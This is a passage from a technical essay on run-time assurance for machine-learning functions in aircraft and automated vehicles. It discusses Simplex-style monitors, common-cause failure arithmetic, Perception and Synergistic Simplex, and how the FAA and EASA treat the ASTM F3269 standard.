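1. Engineers can write every relevant hazard as a limit on something measurable.
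2. The monitor detects an approach to the limit in time.
3. The recovery works from every point at which the monitor might start it.
4. The data are sound.
5. The safeguards do not fail together with the complex function.

If all five are true, the complex function needs less evidence of its own, because its mistakes cannot take the aircraft past a limit.

### Writing hazards as limits

Hobbs and colleagues define safety through inequalities that the state of the system must satisfy. One of their examples is a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from a lead aircraft at the same altitude. If the lead is at (*x*ₗ, *y*ₗ) and the wingman at (*x*_w, *y*_w), the limit is:

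√((*x*ₗ − *x*_w)² + (*y*ₗ − *y*_w)²) − 30 ≥ 0

A monitor can check this from two positions. Other hazards depend on the order of events. A cargo drone might need someone on the ground to confirm that the area is clear before it releases its load, and the drone's position and speed don't show whether that has happened. Engineers can usually handle such a rule by adding a variable that records the confirmation, or by using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequence.

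Unforeseen hazards are a more serious problem. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Innocuity means, roughly, that whatever a system does beyond its intended job causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA wants research into the unexpected behaviour of trained systems and into whether designers can describe the operating environment and the necessary constraints well enough.

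Missing requirements also weaken conventional certification, but someone reading ordinary code may notice behaviour that nobody asked for. If engineers forget to specify a limit for a neural network, only testing is likely to reveal the hazard.

### Detecting and recovering in time

A proof that the monitor acts in time applies to a model of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the proof no longer holds if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. One remedy is to model a range of possible behaviour, but the monitor then has to act earlier.

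Suppose the wingman is closing on the lead at 20 metres per second and can slow down at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to match the lead's speed, so the monitor must act when the two are 70 metres apart to keep 30 metres between them. If the lead might slow down at 3 metres per second squared at the same time, the closing speed falls at only 2 metres per second squared. The wingman then needs 100 metres, and the monitor must act at 130. Acting that early would interrupt many approaches that a competent pilot would complete safely.

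The recovery must also succeed from every state in which the monitor might start it. Coverage under F3269 depends on design-time evidence, so run-time assurance still requires design-time assurance, though for what should be a smaller problem.

How much design-time work run-time assurance saves depends on how easily the vehicle can reach safety. A car can brake to a halt, and a delivery drone can release a parachute. An airliner over an ocean may have to fly for hours and then land, so its recovery function would have to be a nearly complete autopilot. Run-time assurance would save much less work in that case, because the autopilot would itself have to be certified.

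In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a secondary system that can guarantee safe performance should be the backup and not the primary system. The F-16's backup is a five-g pull-up, which can prevent a crash but cannot fly a mission. For the airliner, a recovery function that could finish the flight could probably fly all of it, so the complex function would have to offer some other benefit, such as lower fuel use, that justified the added risk. The FAA also asks how to establish that the evaluation model is correct and how much confidence to require in the secondary system's guarantee.

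### Checking the data

Even a perfect monitor can make the wrong decision if its data are false, as the accidents involving MCAS showed. ASTM allows designers to combine readings from several low-quality sensors into a better estimate, or to calculate a quantity from other measurements as a "sanity check". A drone could compare its pressure altitude with a height from satellite positioning.

Images are harder to check. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for a delivery vehicle that measures the sharpness of each camera image and rejects those below a threshold. This could catch a fogged lens, but a network can also misread a sharp image. When the monitor detects a violation, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, which has no equivalent for an aircraft in flight, and only a human safety driver can release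 the brake.

### Why independence matters

Suppose the complex function misbehaves once per 1,000 flight hours and recovery fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, the hazard rate is:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million per hour

Now suppose 1 per cent of misbehaviours also disable the recovery. The other 99 per cent still face the ordinary risk of a failed recovery, so the rate becomes:

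1/1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 1 in 100,000 per hour

The hazard is now about 100 times as frequent. The table gives the results for other shares, and for a recovery that is ten times as reliable:

| Misbehaviours that also disable the recovery | Recovery otherwise fails once in 10,000 demands | Recovery otherwise fails once in 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 100 million hours |
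| 0.01% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

At 1 per cent, a better recovery makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining failures have a common cause. A power failure, the loss of satellite positioning, or a mistaken requirement that both development teams followed could disable both functions. The complex function might also create an emergency that the recovery cannot handle, for example by letting the aircraft become too slow to pull up.

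Flight testing cannot easily show that the shared part is small. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one misbehaviour in 10,000 disables the recovery, engineers would have to observe about 30,000 misbehaviours without a joint failure. If one misbehaviour occurred every 1,000 flight hours, that would take 30 million hours. Engineers could create faults in a simulator instead, but they could test only the faults they had thought of.

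Most of the evidence therefore has to come from design features such as separate sensors, processors and power supplies, so it is a significant weakness that F3269 only recommends partitioning. A designer could meet the standard's mandatory requirements on bounds, timing, recovery and data checks even if the safeguards share too much with the complex function.

### The level the safeguards must meet

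The trusted parts must meet the assurance level required for the hazard they guard against, because there is no accepted evidence of how often the complex function misbehaves. If that function needed constant recoveries, the aircraft's safety would depend entirely on the trusted parts.

If the complex function has a good record, a designer could reasonably ask an authority to give credit for a modest rate of misbehaviour and accept a less reliable recovery. About 3,000 representative flight hours without misbehaviour would support a rate of no more than once per 1,000 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate of once per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours.

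Nagarajan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on cheap autopilots for light aircraft. They write that designers need not treat the complex function as a complete black box, and can get partial credit for development assurance already done on it. This credit is hard to quantify because an assurance level measures how rigorously a team developed something, not how often it fails. A designer cannot look up a failure rate for level C software and put it into the calculation.

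Taking credit also makes upgrades harder, although ASTM presents quick upgrades of the complex function as a benefit of the method. If a new version misbehaves once every 10 hours instead of once every 1,000, the hazard rate in the independent case rises from 1 in 10 million hours to 1 in 100,000. If the designer took no credit for the old version, the safety argument can still hold, provided the safeguards cover everything the new version might do. Otherwise the designer has to gather the evidence again. In its roadmap, the FAA expects each new version of a trained system to go through safety assurance.

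### Monitoring perception

Auto GCAS can use a relatively simple monitor because its map includes the terrain. A monitor that protects against unmapped obstacles, such as a vehicle on a runway, must detect them itself. Engineers use neural networks to detect such obstacles because simpler software usually performs worse. A simple monitor may miss obstacles that the network detects, or intervene because of objects that the network correctly ignores. A monitor as capable as the network could be just as hard to certify.

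Aniculaesei and colleagues describe Certified Control, a variation of Simplex in which the main controller must attach a certificate with evidence that its proposed action is safe. The monitor checks the certificate and blocks or replaces the action if the evidence is inadequate. Checking that laser measurements show a clear path may be easier than finding the path. But the monitor will also block a good action if the controller cannot supply evidence for it.

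Another approach is to limit the vehicle to speeds at which a simple detector is good enough. Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, uses conventional software and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The software is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if:

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The values of *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. If *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres, for example, the monitor is certain to detect a half-metre obstacle within 20 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 14 metres per second, or from 12 if the monitor takes half a second to respond. The network might detect the obstacle much earlier, but the guarantee applies only up to the lower speed.

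### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex is often too cautious because its monitor does not identify which lane an obstacle is in. It may stop the car for something safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the monitor and the machine-learning software exchange information.

When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the learning software the limits that the action would have broken, and the software then generates another. If the new action also fails the check, the monitor uses its own fallback. This does not weaken the safety argument, because the monitor still checks every action.

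Sending information the other way, from the learning software to the monitor, is more controversial because safety-critical designs normally forbid a monitor to rely on unverified output. Here the monitor uses the software's unverified estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle that the software has missed. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane and ignores it if it is further away.

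Bansal and colleagues allow a monitor to use another function's output only if that output is independent of the function being checked. By their definition, no information may flow between lane detection and obstacle detection in either direction. They also prohibit the monitor from using anything upstream of obstacle detection, because a single fault could then corrupt both the monitor and obstacle detection. Under these conditions, they prove that a failure of obstacle detection alone is harmless if lane detection is correct. The proof also assumes that obstacles are stationary and that the sensors work.

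The design gives up some protection when both learned functions fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads directly to unsafe behaviour, and *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault that no monitor catches. Let *f*₃ be the probability that a lane-detection fault misleads the monitor. The last column uses illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Design | Probability of unsafe behaviour when both functions fail | Example |
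|---|---|---|
| Learning software alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 60% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 32% |

Bansal and colleagues note that neither Simplex design guarantees safety in this case. They compare correct lane detection to working brakes, which a safe car needs anyway. The comparison is weak because a learned lane detector lacks the conventional evidence that manufacturers can produce for brakes.

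Two outputs can also fail from a common cause even if neither depends on the other. In the main experiments, the lane and obstacle estimates came from the same end-to-end driving model, using the same camera and lidar, so glare or an unfamiliar scene could corrupt both. The ban on upstream information does not prevent this, because a fault in the shared processing can still reach the monitor through the lane estimate.

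The researchers ran each design ten times per scenario in simulation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learning software on its own hit it every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. When it was in the next lane, none of the designs hit it, but Perception Simplex completed only one of its ten runs and Synergistic Simplex completed seven.

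In a separate simulator, the researchers tested the link that sends limits back to the planning software. With an obstacle in its own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Neither set of tests included faulty lane detection, so they measured the benefit of trusting the learning software's output but not the harm when that output is wrong.

The method might suit an aircraft taxiing past parked equipment. In flight, other aircraft move and stopping is impossible, so the method would need a different guarantee and a different fallback. Under F3269, the input manager would also have to check the lane estimate first, which might be as hard as checking a cropped image.

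### How authorities treat the method

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA treated run-time assurance of AI as a research topic, not an established means of compliance. It planned to evaluate by the end of 2025 whether a digital twin, a software model that runs alongside the real system, could monitor AI in operation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report on research from 2021 to 2024, assesses run-time assurance alongside other methods.

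The FAA handles current applications through issue papers, which set out criteria for a particular project. It wants to begin with less critical functions and lower-risk aircraft. It suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control.

That approach gives authorities useful experience, but not at level A, where run-time assurance would help most because engineers have no accepted way to assure a trained function directly. Safeguards at that level must also meet the most demanding requirements. Safeguards take relatively little work at level D, but engineers may also be able to assure the function directly there.

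The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. In 2024 it thought harmonised international methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible within three to five years. It expected work on learning systems to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, and suggested these systems might need new rules for active monitoring or repeated certification. The self-improving autopilot in F3269's appendix is a learning system, even though an FAA specialist contributed the example.

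The roadmap scheduled two draft AI policies for late 2024 and at least one position paper on specific uses for early 2026. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE are developing a machine-learning standard that concerns evidence for the trained function itself. The draft stops at level C, leaving a gap at levels A and B that run-time assurance might fill. The FAA's roadmap lists this future standard as part of its plan for AI, along with DO-178C, DO-254 and other existing documents, but it does not list F3269.

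European authorities have worked from general principles and standards towards individual applications, while the FAA has started with individual projects. EASA's recent move towards AI requirements for each domain brings the two approaches closer. EASA's risk assessment for drones, which the ALAADy study used, already allows for a run-time monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor can enforce limits on flight time, altitude or speed as well as a geofence. Using a monitor this way is easier to justify than using one to replace level A evidence, because keeping a drone away from people reduces the harm that any failure can cause.

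Costello and Xu, researchers in naval aviation, have proposed a design close to F3269. According to a summary by Aniculaesei and colleagues, the monitor receives the aircraft's current state and a prediction of its future state. If the aircraft is about to leave the "clearance envelope" for autonomous behaviour, the monitor switches the aircraft's guidance to deterministic software. The authority could then concentrate on the envelope and the fallback, but it would still need evidence for all five premises.

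F3269 is current, but an authority may not have accepted it for a particular aircraft. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight may lead to its wider use. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the rule would replace case-by-case certification with "airworthiness acceptance" based on industry consensus standards. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advises manufacturers to prepare their design and production processes for standards that the FAA accepts. F3269 is a consensus standard, but the FAA would still have to accept it for this purpose.

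The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. An executive order required the final rule by 2 April 2026, and a separate law required it by 7 December. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July.

Part 108 could also make monitoring easier. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. A drone could then rely more on a radio receiver, which is much simpler to certify than a camera and a neural network. The exceptions include aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas, where drones might still need to detect aircraft that do not broadcast. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing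 collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.
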